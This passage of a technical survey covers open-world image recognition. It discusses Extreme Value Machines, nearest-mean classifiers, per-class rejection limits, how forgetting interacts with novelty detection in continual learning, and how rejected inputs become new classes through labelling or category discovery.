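The gain requires more memory. For 200 classes, the Extreme Value Machine kept 74,845 of 255,224 training examples, or about 374 per class, whereas NNO stores one mean per class. The method's statistical justification is also weaker than you would expect from its name, because the fits are meant to use only extreme values, but the best setting on ImageNet used 33,998 half-distances per fit, about half the size of the training set. Rudd and colleagues found this "surprising and counter-intuitive" and suggested that data with thousands of features have many more boundary points.

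### When other known classes set the boundary

Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, object that the distance between two known classes doesn't indicate where an unknown class will lie. Suppose all the dogs in the training data lie within 1 unit of 0 and the nearest frogs are at 100. The half-distances are about 50, so a dog at 0 might get a scale of 50. With a shape of 3, it would include a raccoon at 20 with a probability of 0.94, even though the raccoon is at least 19 units from every dog. The accepted region is bounded but consists mostly of open space.

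To test this, they generated two-feature data with three known classes and one unknown class. The unknown class was well separated from the others, and the known class closest to it was also isolated. The Extreme Value Machine had an AUROC of 0.853, while their two alternatives scored 0.997 and 0.999.

The simpler alternative measures the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbour of any class. It rejects a new input if the nearest training example is unusually far away compared with these distances. The developer can set the limit by choosing what share of known inputs the system may wrongly reject, say 1%.

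Real data may be less extreme than the simulation. On a standard collection of letters described by 16 features, the Extreme Value Machine was competitive with the simpler alternative, though the other alternative performed best. The objection also applies to tuning. Developers tune both NNO and the Extreme Value Machine by treating some known classes as unknown, which Vignotto and Engelke warn can mislead.

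### Faster updates with a fixed budget

The original update procedure refits every boundary, although most new images are too far away to affect most old boundaries. *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines* (Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues, 2022) avoids unnecessary refits by storing one more number for each extreme vector, the distance to the farthest example used in its fit. Suppose a dog's boundary depends on four frogs, the farthest of them 6 units away. A new raccoon at 9 units cannot be among the four nearest, so the boundary stays the same. If the raccoon is at 5 units, it replaces the farthest frog and the system refits the boundary.

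The result is the same as refitting everything, as long as the system has not discarded any examples. The share of boundaries that need updating depends on how much data arrives at once. On a set of handwritten digits, it was 0.56% with batches of 5 images and 5 examples per fit, and nearly 100% with batches of 250 images and 250 examples per fit.

Koch and colleagues also fixed the number of extreme vectors per class, choosing those that best cover the other examples. They tested the system on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50 classes known and 50 unknown. The system started with two classes and learned the other known classes one at a time. When the threshold let through 10% or 1% of unknown images, the system with 10 vectors per class correctly labelled clearly more known images than earlier versions did. At 0.1%, all the methods performed about equally.

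In a face recognition test, partial fitting made training 28 times faster on average. Learning the final group of people took 0.7 seconds instead of 27. The method was about as accurate as its competitors with a single vector per person.

These updates change only the classifier, not the network that produces the features. For the CIFAR-100 test, Koch and colleagues had already fine-tuned that network on CIFAR-100 images. A deployed system may not have features that suit new kinds of object as well.

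### Learning the features along with the classes

Mancini and colleagues introduced Deep NNO, which replaces W with a neural network and trains the whole network each time new classes arrive. The score for a class is e^(−s/2), where s is the distance from the image's features to the class mean. Training raises the score for the correct class and lowers the others.

When the network changes, the features of every image change, so the stored means go out of date. Most of the old training images are no longer available for recalculating them, so Deep NNO keeps 2,000 images in memory, draws 40% of each training batch from them, and updates the means as it trains. It also penalises the network for moving features away from where the previous version placed them. Both measures limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old classes during new training.

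The threshold is again a running average of the scores that images receive for their true class, but wrongly rejected images count three times as much as accepted ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two dogs score 0.8 and 0.4. Their plain average is 0.6, which would push the threshold up. The weighted average is (0.8 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.5, so the threshold doesn't change.

Mancini and colleagues compared Deep NNO with NNO on CIFAR-100, starting with 20 known classes and growing to 50. Both used the same type of network, but NNO's features stayed fixed after the first 20 classes. Without unknown classes in the test, Deep NNO was on average more than 16 percentage points more accurate. With 50 unknown classes, it led by 9 points on average and by nearly 15 at the end. The growing lead suggests that the fixed features suited the later classes less and less. (With new training images collected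 from the web, the lead was smaller.)

### A separate limit for each class

*Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2020) builds on Deep NNO by training the network to form tighter classes. Its global loss pulls each image towards its class mean and away from the others. Its local loss compares images within a training batch. For example, suppose an image of a dog has another dog at a squared distance of 1 and a frog at 2. Their similarities to the first dog are e^(−1) and e^(−2), so the second dog accounts for 73% of the total. The local loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and it falls as the dogs move together or the frog moves away.

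They also give each class c its own maximum distance, Δ_c. The system learns it from stored images that it has not used to train the network. If one of these dogs falls outside the limit for dogs, the limit grows, and if a frog falls inside, it shrinks. (The formula printed in the paper has the signs reversed, which would shrink the limit around correctly accepted dogs.)

Limits set from the training images are misleading because the network has already learned to place those images close to their class means. Fontanel and colleagues showed this on a collection of household objects in which the test images contained different individual objects from the training images. They applied four rules to the same features. The table gives the percentage of known images that each rule rejected, counting only those the system would otherwise have labelled correctly.

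| Rejection rule | Known images rejected | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Deep NNO's running threshold | 84.4 | 98.8 |
| Limit per class, learned during network training | 83.0 | 98.6 |
| One limit for all classes, learned on separate images | 4.4 | 26.9 |
| Limit per class, learned on separate images | 27.4 | 65.2 |

Deep NNO's threshold rejected more than four in five of the known mugs and apples that the system had recognised here, but Mancini and colleagues found that it rarely rejected known images on CIFAR-100. A threshold based on training scores can evidently fail when the objects in use look a little different from those in training.

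Separate limits per class gave the largest difference between the two rejection rates, but they may not be necessary. Both single-limit rules reject images by their distance from the nearest mean, one very strictly and the other very loosely. A single limit between those two might have come close to the results in the table's last row. Even the best rule accepted more than a third of the unknown images.

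The learned limits also share a weakness with the Extreme Value Machine. If every dog lies within 1 unit of the dog mean and the nearest frog is 100 units from it, any limit between 1 and 100 produces no errors on the stored images, so training does not favor a tight limit over a loose one.

The complete system still improved on Deep NNO. The average of known-class accuracy and unknown rejection rose by 4.8 percentage points on the household objects, 3.4 points on Core50 (objects filmed under varying conditions), and 2 points on CIFAR-100. On the household objects, using either clustering loss alone gave a smaller improvement than using both.

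### Reserving space for future classes

A more recent method, retentive angular representation learning (RARL), avoids moving class means by choosing all the class positions before training (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Evolving from Unknown to Known*). It compares features by direction only. Each class is assigned a fixed direction, called its prototype, and the angle between any two prototypes is the same. Known classes take some of these directions, and the rest remain free for later classes.

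With two features, there are three such directions, 120 degrees apart. Suppose the system assigns one to dogs and another to frogs, leaving the third free. Earlier methods with fixed prototypes train the network to keep both classes away from the free direction. Yang and colleagues argue that unknown images then tend to land in the narrow gap between dogs and frogs, where they are hard to reject. RARL leaves the free prototype out of the loss, so that unknown images can land in the wider space around it. When the system learns raccoons, it assigns them that prototype, and the features of dogs and frogs need to move less.

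RARL also creates artificial classes by blending each training image with images from the other classes in its batch. Training the network to separate real images from these blends makes the known classes more compact. RARL has only a few stored images of each old class. To protect these classes, it understates how well the stored images match their prototypes, which gives those images more influence on training.

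Yang and colleagues tested RARL on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using the classes due to be learned next as the unknown ones. They report that it outperformed the earlier open-set and class-incremental methods they tested. But the idea is weaker than it looks in the two-feature picture. With 100 equally spaced prototypes, the angle between any two is only 90.6 degrees, so the free directions are no farther from the known classes than those classes are from one another. The number of features also limits the number of prototypes, and therefore how many classes the system can learn.

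A classifier with fixed prototypes still needs a way to choose its acceptance threshold. According to *PACO* (2026), which concerns the discovery of new categories in a stream, most methods still tune thresholds on validation data or derive them from assumptions about the unknown classes. Some recent systems, though, set a separate threshold for each class. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that identifies drones by their radio signals and stores a mean, a threshold and a covariance matrix for each class. The matrix records how widely the class spreads in different directions.

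Better features may even make a single threshold less reliable for unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that classifiers often accept such inputs with high confidence, and that stronger networks can increase the risk. Their method accepts an input only if the predicted class has enough evidence of its own, and it uses only known examples to set the balance between local and overall evidence. It works with a fixed list of classes, so it does not address how that evidence should change when the system learns a new class.

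## How is forgetting old classes connected with detecting new ones?

When a neural network learns new classes, its features for every image can change, including images of old classes. If dogs are an old class, the same change can make the network mislabel a dog or reject it as unknown. Forgetting and detection are also connected in theory, because a network that learns classes in batches has to work out which batch an input comes from, and that requires detecting inputs from outside each batch.

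NNO avoids forgetting because it keeps its features fixed and only adds a mean for each new class, but most newer systems change at least part of the network.

### How new training disturbs old classes

In the earlier NNO example, the dog mean was (0, 0) and the distance limit was 2. If the developer then trains the network on raccoons, this might shift the features of dogs and similar animals by 2.5 units. The average dog moves to (0, 2.5), so the system rejects it. An unknown fox moves from (0, −2.5) to (0, 0), so the system accepts it as a typical dog. Deep NNO updates the mean, but this is not enough if training has also spread some dogs farther from the mean than the limit.

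A softmax classifier has no stored means, but its logits have the same problem. If the new training images are all raccoons, training raises the raccoon logit relative to the others, and there are no dog images to counteract this. A dog image's highest logit might fall from 9 to 5. If the system's threshold for the highest logit is 6, it then rejects the dog as unknown, even if "dog" is still the top class.

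In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied the detection of unknown inputs in class-incremental learning, where a network learns classes in successive batches and must then choose among all of them without being told which batch an input's class came from. They combined four class-incremental methods with 15 ways of detecting unknown inputs. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL, a method that stores old examples, was much less confident about old classes than about new ones, so old classes were harder to tell from unknown inputs. It was also overconfident about images from six unrelated datasets. With more batches, the detectors' AUROC fell further below their AUROC on a network trained on all the classes together.

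### Ways to limit forgetting

The most popular remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored old images into later training, as Deep NNO does. The stored set is usually small, so the network still tends to favour recent classes. A memory of 2,000 images, for example, holds only 20 of the 500 training images for each CIFAR-100 class. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) add in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* that keeping old data may breach privacy rules in fields such as healthcare. Because each stored image has a large influence on training, replay also makes it easier for an attacker to corrupt the classifier.

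Another remedy protects the weights that old classes depend on. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) estimates the importance Ω_i of each weight θ_i and adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ Σ_i Ω_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the weight before the new training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty when the weight's importance is 10, but only 0.001 when its importance is 0.1. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights. It compares the network's outputs for the old classes with those of its previous version, both computed on the new images.

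Hard attention to the task (HAT) protects weights more strictly. It learns which neurons each batch needs and blocks changes to any weight that connects two neurons needed by earlier batches. This almost eliminates forgetting within a batch, but the network gradually runs out of free neurons. SupSup, a related method, never changes the weights and selects a different subset of them for each batch. Both methods were designed for settings where someone tells the system which batch an input comes from.

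Developers can also pretrain an encoder, the part of the network that produces features, on a large collection of images and then freeze it. They then train only small added modules, called adapters, and a separate output layer for each batch. Freezing prevents new training from damaging the encoder, but adapters shared between batches still need protection.

### A batch and a class within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, developed a theory that connects these remedies with the detection of unknown classes. It starts from a basic rule of probability:

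P(class) = P(batch) × P(class within the batch)

Suppose a network learned dogs and cats in its first batch and frogs and ducks in its second. For a photograph of a dog, it gives probabilities of 0.72 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat", 0.15 for "frog" and 0.05 for "duck". The probabilities for the first batch add up to 0.80, and "dog" accounts for 0.90 of that total. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.90 gives the original probability for "dog", 0.72.

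The theory measures errors by the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss of 0.22 for the batch and the loss of 0.11 for the class within it add up to 0.33, the loss for the full answer. Improving either part therefore improves the whole classifier, as long as the other part stays the same.

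After HAT learned CIFAR-100 in ten batches of ten classes, it labelled 84.0% of the test images correctly when told which batch each image's class belonged to, but only 41.1% when it had to choose among all 100 classes. The network could still distinguish most of the old classes from others in the same batch, so the lower accuracy came largely from choosing the wrong batch rather than forgetting the old classes.

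### Choosing a batch by detecting outsiders

Suppose each batch of classes has its own detector, which outputs the probability that an input belongs to that batch. Frogs are outsiders to the detector for dogs and cats, even though the system learned them in another batch. Kim and colleagues proved that if a system detects outsiders well, it also identifies the right batch well, and vice versa.

If a network chooses batches well, its probability for each batch can serve as the output of that batch's detector. In the example, the detector for dogs and cats outputs 0.80, and the detector for frogs and ducks outputs 0.20. The ideal outputs are 1 and 0, so each detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 and has a loss of 0.22. With more batches, the wrong ones share the remaining 0.20, so none of their detectors has a loss above 0.22.

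To go the other way, divide each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs. If the detectors output 0.9 and 0.2 for a dog, the first batch gets a probability of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. When there are T batches and no detector has a loss above δ, the theorem gives

batch-choice loss ≤ T(e^δ − 1)

This is the general formula of Kim and colleagues, simplified for detectors with equal limits. Their proof also contains a tighter bound, ln(1 + T(e^δ − 1)), which they loosen in the final step. The table gives both bounds for δ = 0.01 and the lowest probability that the tighter bound allows for the correct batch.

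| Batches | Stated bound | Tighter bound | Lowest probability of the correct batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With 100 batches, the guarantee on the loss is therefore weak even though every detector is almost perfect. The system would still choose the right batch, because a loss of 0.01 means that the correct detector outputs at least 0.99 and every other detector outputs at most 0.01. The many small outputs add up and lower the probability of the correct batch, but it remains the highest.

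In practice, the harder requirement is for all the detectors to be right about the same input. If each one made a serious error on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all of them would be right on 90% of inputs with 10 batches but only 37% with 100.

Kim and colleagues also proved that a good class-incremental classifier always contains good detectors. Adding up the class probabilities in each batch produces these detectors, so developers don't have to build them separately. In the example, "dog" has a probability of 0.72, so its batch must have a probability of at least 0.72.

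### Extending the theory to unknown classes

The detectors above only need to distinguish known classes from one another. A detector for dogs and cats could reject every frog and duck but accept raccoons, because raccoons are not part of the test. A classifier can therefore learn new classes without forgetting old ones and still be bad at open-set recognition.

Kim and colleagues added an artificial batch for everything the system has not learned. Its score is the probability that every detector rejects the input, assuming the detectors are independent. The system then divides this score and each detector's output by the sum of them all.

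| Input | Output for dogs and cats | Output for frogs and ducks | Score for "unknown" | Final probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Raccoon | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.71 |

Without the artificial batch, the raccoon would get a probability of 0.67 for the batch of frogs and ducks, although both detectors rejected it. A softmax over the known classes has the same problem.

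The theorem extends to this setting if the detectors also have low losses on unknown classes. If each loss is 0.01, the new bound is about 0.11 for 10 batches and 2.7 for 100. This condition is much harder to check than the original one, because a developer can test the dog detector on stored examples of frogs but not on animals the system hasn't encountered yet.

The theory is also limited to finished classifiers and does not explain how to train one. It represents forgetting only as a higher loss in predicting the batch, the class within it, or both. Kim and colleagues also assume that classes do not overlap, which excludes a photograph correctly labelled both "dog" and "Labrador". They treat new dog photographs that arrive in a later batch as more data for the batch that first contained dogs.

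### Does better detection improve learning?

Kim and colleagues first tested the theory by applying ODIN to 13 networks that had learned CIFAR-100 in ten batches. ODIN is a detection method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing a softmax score, so it requires no new training. AUROC here measures how well the part of the network for one batch ranks that batch's images above those from the other batches.

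In 12 of the 13 networks, AUROC and accuracy rose or fell together. For DER++, a replay method, AUROC rose from 86.0% to 88.2% and accuracy from 53.7% to 55.3%. For BiC, another replay method, both fell. The exception was LwF, whose accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8% although its AUROC fell slightly. Kim and colleagues attribute this exception to LwF's strong bias towards recent classes, which ODIN's rescaling partly corrected.

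The relationship is looser across different networks. A-GEM and HAT both had an AUROC of about 78%, but A-GEM's accuracy was 9.3% and HAT's was 41.1%. AUROC measures each detector separately, while choosing a batch requires comparing the outputs of different detectors. If the detector for dogs usually gives outputs twice as high as the one for frogs, the system will choose dogs too often, even if each detector ranks images perfectly.

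Kim and colleagues then trained HAT and SupSup with a stronger detection method, CSI. CSI trains the network to group images of the same class and treats rotated copies of the images as additional classes, which stand in for unknown ones. The table gives AUROC and accuracy in percent for HAT with each detection method.

| Dataset and batches | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: accuracy | CSI: AUROC | CSI: accuracy |
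|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 batches | 82.5 | 62.6 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 batches | 77.8 | 41.2 | 84.5 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 batches | 75.4 | 25.8 | 86.5 | 54.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 5 batches | 72.3 | 38.6 | 76.5 | 45.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 batches | 71.8 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 47.1 |

CSI also improves classification within a batch, so better detection explains only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with ten batches, accuracy when told the batch rose from 84.0% with HAT to 92.0% with CSI. Of the images that HAT labelled correctly when told the batch, it labelled 49% correctly without being told. With CSI, the share was 69%. If only classification within batches had improved, overall accuracy would have risen to about 45%, so most of the increase to 63.3% came from choosing batches better.

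Across the five tests, HAT with CSI averaged 59.7% and SupSup with CSI 61.2%, compared with 47.7% for BiC, the best existing method. Neither new method stored any old images. Using a few stored images to put the detectors on a common scale raised the averages to 62.1% for HAT with CSI and 61.7% for SupSup with CSI.

### Stored examples as outsiders

Kim and colleagues also developed MORE, which combines replay with a frozen encoder. They pretrained the encoder on 611 ImageNet classes, after removing 389 that resembled classes in the tests. MORE trains an adapter and an output layer for each batch, and uses HAT's method to protect the parts that earlier batches need. Each output layer has an extra "outsider" output, which is trained on the stored images of old classes. MORE can later retrain the output layers of earlier batches to reject newer classes too. Its final score also depends on how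 far the input is from each class mean.

In the following tests, every method used the same pretrained encoder. Accuracy covers all classes at the end of training. AUROC measures how well the system distinguished the classes it had learned so far from the unseen classes in later batches. Both are percentages, averaged over the five tests.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
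| MORE | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| PASS | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| DER++ | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| SupSup | 62.7 | 80.9 |
| HAT | 62.7 | 80.5 |
| MUC | 58.8 | 81.0 |

MORE was the most accurate method and the best at detecting unknown classes, but among the other methods higher accuracy did not bring better detection. MUC was almost ten points less accurate than PASS but detected unknown classes better. This is consistent with the theory, which requires an accurate class-incremental classifier to detect outsiders only when they come from other classes it has learned.

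Using old images as outsiders also seems to require fewer of them. When Kim and colleagues halved the memory for stored images, MORE's average accuracy fell by 0.2 points and DER++'s fell by 4.7.

### How detection changes as learning proceeds

In *Continual Novelty Detection*, Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) tracked the detection of unknown classes over a sequence of training stages. At each stage, they divided the test images into those from known classes that the network still labelled correctly ("In"), those it had once labelled correctly but now got wrong ("Forg"), and those from classes it had not yet learned ("Out").

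The main test divided TinyImageNet into ten batches of 20 classes. The network had a separate output layer for each batch and was told which one to use when labelling known images. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, since the network learned each batch. AUROC, in percent, is calculated from the softmax score near the end of the sequence and excludes known images that the network labelled incorrectly.

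| Training | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting | AUROC, latest classes | AUROC, earlier classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 38.0 | 36.5 | 80 | 64 |
| MAS | 61.6 | 2.0 | 74 | 75 |
| LwF | 69.4 | 3.5 | 77 | 77 |

Without protection against forgetting, the softmax score no longer separated earlier classes well from unknown ones, even for images that the network still labelled correctly. Forgetting can thus make rejection less reliable before it causes a wrong label. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) largely prevented this, but they made the newest classes harder to distinguish from unknown ones, because the constraints that protected old classes also made new ones harder to learn.

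Aljundi and colleagues found that the plain softmax score worked best overall. A more elaborate score, which measures distances to stored class means, did considerably worse on TinyImageNet. The stored means had become outdated, while the softmax score always comes from the current network. With one replay method, the distance-based score was close to random.

They also found a likely reason why the softmax score itself declines. After the first stage, known images had much larger feature magnitudes than unknown ones, but this difference disappeared in later stages. Vaze and colleagues had argued that, in networks trained only once, this difference is part of why simple scores work.

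Forgotten images were very hard to distinguish from images of unseen classes. In the TinyImageNet test without protection against forgetting, the best threshold on the softmax score put 49.4% of them in the wrong group near the end of the sequence, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was much easier when the unseen classes came from a different dataset. In a sequence that moved from flowers to scenes, birds, cars and other subjects, ODIN had an error of 4.2%. A system that keeps learning similar classes may therefore reject a forgotten image of a dog and send it for labelling as if it showed a new animal.

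As a partial remedy, Aljundi and colleagues replaced the stored means with the final layer's weights, which point roughly towards the class means and change along with the network. Combining these weights with a measure of how clearly the best class stands out from the next closest raised average AUROC on TinyImageNet from 71.0% to 72.8% without protection against forgetting, and from 80.3% to 81.6% with LwF.

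Miao and colleagues tried to correct the scores with bi-directional energy regularization, which freezes the network and trains an additional classifier used only for detection. The training treats blends of images from two new classes as unknown inputs, which reduces overconfidence in the new classes. It treats blends of old and new images as examples of the old class, which raises the scores of old classes. They report better detection than with the existing methods they tested. The labels for known classes don't change because the original classifier stays the same.

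### Open-world methods since 2025

Gupta and colleagues removed the stored images from MORE. Their system, BUILD, keeps the frozen encoder, the protected adapters and the separate output layers, but trains each output layer only on its own batch. It then applies an existing detection score to each output layer and chooses the batch with the best score. They report that in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, BUILD was about as accurate as MORE and rejected unknown classes at least as well. If this holds more widely, classifiers can choose batches well without replay, which takes up storage and raises privacy concerns.

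Other methods, like RARL, reserve feature space for later classes. *Open Horizons* (2025) describes OrCo, which generates separate points for these classes, and another method that keeps known classes compact and fills the gaps between them with artificial classes.

Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer*, argue that most tests are too simple because each known class appears in only one batch. In their example, a robot first learns golden retrievers as "dog" and correctly rejects a wolf. It later learns Labradors under the same label and, because the wolf resembles them, starts to call the wolf a dog. Learning a wider range of dogs has made rejection worse, even though no new class was added. *OpenHAIV* (2025) similarly argues that new data in practice are likely to mix known and unknown classes.

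Li and colleagues conclude that detection errors and classification errors affect each other, and they present this as a challenge to earlier work, including that of Kim and colleagues. Their disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Kim and colleagues write the loss of a finished classifier as the sum of two parts, and they explicitly allow training to change both parts together. The wolf example shows that training can do this, which is consistent with writing the loss as a sum.

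Their own system, HoliTrans, adapts a pretrained encoder to the first batch and then freezes it. It expands the features with a random non-linear projection, meant to make classes easier to separate, and compares inputs with class means. It sets the acceptance threshold using artificial known inputs generated around each mean and artificial unknown inputs generated between pairs of means. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found that classifiers based on class means did better than softmax classifiers, the opposite of what Aljundi and colleagues had found for detection scores. This is probably because the newer methods rely on pretrained features that change little, so the means do not become outdated.

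The table compares HoliTrans with MORE and Pro-KT, another open-world method. In the CIFAR-100 test, unknown images reappear over time. In the Core50 test, known objects also return under new conditions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: unknowns accepted | Core50: accuracy | Core50: AUROC | Core50: unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
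| MORE | 71.6 | 71.7 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 51.7 |
| Pro-KT | 77.9 | 74.5 | 39.7 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 45.1 |
| HoliTrans | 85.1 | 85.8 | 19.3 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 9.7 |

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The published algorithm adds the artificial inputs to the test set and searches the combined set for the best threshold. If that search uses the labels of the real test images, the figures for HoliTrans are too favourable. On Core50, accuracy equals AUROC for two of the three methods, which is odd because the two metrics measure different things. Li and colleagues list many other combinations of learning and detection methods with an AUROC far below 50%, in one case about 10%. Reversing the detection scores in that case would raise the AUROC to about 90%, so the low figures may reflect an error in how the scores were used.

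The system in *OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) discovers new classes itself before learning them. The paper reports a highest average accuracy of 82.5% over four rounds and a minimum accuracy of 65.9%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors come from forgetting old classes, missing unknown inputs or grouping those inputs wrongly.

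## How does a rejected input become a new class?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers supplied each new class as a set of correctly labelled examples. A system in use has only a pool of inputs that it rejected. Before training can begin, a person or program must select the inputs worth keeping, group those that belong together, decide whether a group is large enough to learn, and name it. Bendale and Boult's definition covers all of this with a single labelling step.

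### What the pool contains

Suppose a system receives 1,000 photographs, 10% of them from unknown classes. It rejects 80% of the unknown photographs and wrongly rejects 10% of the known ones.

| Photographs | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From known classes | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| From unknown classes | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

More than half of the pool therefore shows classes that the system already knows. If a person labels all 170 photographs, they label 2.1 for each one that shows a new class. If only 1% of the inputs were unknown, that number would rise to 13. Labeling the photographs of known classes still has some value, because the developer can see which dogs are hard to classify.

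The more unknown classes there are, the longer the system must wait to learn them. Suppose it needs 20 photographs to learn a class. With five equally common unknown classes, every 1,000 inputs add 16 photographs of each class to the pool, so the system needs 1,250 inputs to collect 20 of each. If the same number of unknown photographs is split equally among 50 classes, it needs 12,500 inputs, and by then the pool holds 2,125 photographs.

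If nobody checks the pool, the wrongly rejected photographs can damage the known classes. In the earlier two-feature example, the dog mean was (0, 0) and the raccoon mean (2.5, 3). Suppose a group contains 16 raccoons centred on the raccoon mean and eight wrongly rejected dogs centred on (1.5, 1.8). Its mean is then (2.17, 2.6). On the line between the two means, the boundary moves from 1.95 to 1.69 units from the dog mean, so the system starts to call some dogs raccoons that it used to label correctly. (An attacker could cause the same damage deliberately.)

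The 20 unknown photographs that the classifier accepted are probably the raccoons that look most like dogs, so the system learns the new class from the least dog-like raccoons, even if a person labels every rejected photograph correctly.

### Labels from people and from the web

People can return the 90 known photographs to their classes and name the rest, but a robot that depends on people cannot learn when nobody is available. Mancini and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with web search. When their system rejects an object, it submits the image to Google Image Search, which returns a keyword. A person confirms or corrects the keyword, and the system then downloads training images for that keyword.

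The system can start this process with one rejected photograph instead of waiting for a group to form, and the person only has to check one word. Errors elsewhere in the pool also matter less because the training images come from the web.

In their benchmark tests, Mancini and colleagues collected about 2,000 images per category from Google, Yahoo and Bing. On CIFAR-100 with 50 unknown classes, Deep NNO trained on these web images was on average 3.5 percentage points more accurate than NNO trained on the dataset's own images. The lead was 9 points when Deep NNO was also trained on the dataset's own images. The benefit was smaller on Core50. They attribute this to the difference between web pictures and Core50's images, which show objects from the viewpoint of the person handling them.

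These tests appear to have used the true category names as search terms, so they measure the quality of web images but not whether image search finds the right name. The full process ran only in a demonstration, in which a two-armed robot rejected a red hammer and then learned to recognize it. The process also requires objects that people photograph and name online, which rules out many industrial parts and radio signals.

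### How category discovery works

Category discovery groups unlabelled inputs into classes with the help of labelled examples from other classes. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) distinguishes two basic versions. Novel category discovery assumes that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class. Generalized category discovery allows a mixture of known and new classes, so it is the version that applies to a pool of 90 photographs from known classes and 80 from unknown ones.

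*Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) describes a method built on k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into k groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until the groups stop changing. The discovery method works as follows:

1. Convert the labelled and unlabelled images into features.
2. Estimate k, the total number of known and new classes.
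3. Place one centre at the mean of each known class and the remaining centres among the unlabelled images.
4. Run k-means, but keep every labelled image in the group for its own class.
5. Give the images that joined a known group that group's label, and treat each remaining group as a new class.

The method estimates k by running ordinary k-means on all the data with different values of k, then keeping the value whose groups best match the labelled classes.

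For example, suppose labelled dogs are at 0 and 2 on a single feature, labelled frogs are at 6 and 7, and two unlabelled raccoons are at 20 and 20.5. To calculate accuracy, the method matches each group to at most one class.

| k | Groups | Accuracy on labelled animals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {0, 2, 6, 7}, {20, 20.5} | 50% |
| 3 | {0, 2}, {6, 7}, {20, 20.5} | 100% |
| 4 | {0}, {2}, {6, 7}, {20, 20.5} | 75% |

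With two groups, the raccoons fill one and the dogs and frogs share the other. With four, the dogs are split between two groups. The groups match the labels best when there are three, although only two of the classes have labels. Likewise, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 100 ImageNet classes and a set of 200 bird species, accuracy on the labelled images peaked when the number of groups was close to the true number of classes.

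Other methods revise the estimated number of classes during training. *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* (2023) splits groups that separate cleanly and merges those that overlap, so the estimate can improve along with the features. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) estimates the number every five passes through the data and keeps the largest estimate. It reports that the estimates can still be wrong, especially when the classes differ only in fine details.

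A wrong estimate of the number of new classes reduces accuracy. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) tested a system that discovered CIFAR-100 classes over five stages. When the system had to estimate that number itself, its average overall accuracy fell by about 5.7 points, and its accuracy on the newest classes was between 57% and 69%, depending on the stage.

In experiments on a synthetic dataset, *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* (2025) found that labelling more known classes in advance helps discovery, but that the gains level off. Even with the latest methods, He and colleagues list assigning labels and estimating the number of classes among the unsolved problems.

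### Learning a stream without labels

Category discovery usually starts with a complete collection of images. A deployed system receives its images over time and must also decide when to learn. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, by Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, presents a system that does this without labels for the new classes:

1. It rejects images using a threshold that 95% of known validation images pass.
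2. It waits until the pool contains more than 250 images. (Another passage gives a figure of 50.)
3. It groups them with FINCH, an algorithm that links images to their nearest neighbours and doesn't need the number of groups in advance.
4. It ignores groups that are too small, with 20 images as the minimum for a new class.
5. It measures how widely each remaining group spreads and discards those that seem to mix several classes.
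6. It learns each accepted group as a new class and leaves the other images in the pool.

The check in step 5 is necessary because nearest-neighbour links can join unrelated classes. For instance, a photograph of a bird among flowers may connect a group of birds to a group of flowers. If the system learns such a mixed group, it cannot separate the classes later.

The minimum of 20 images is a compromise between speed and quality. The random error in a class mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so a mean from 20 images has about 2.2 times the error of one from 100. Mensink and colleagues found that 100 images were enough for a stable mean.

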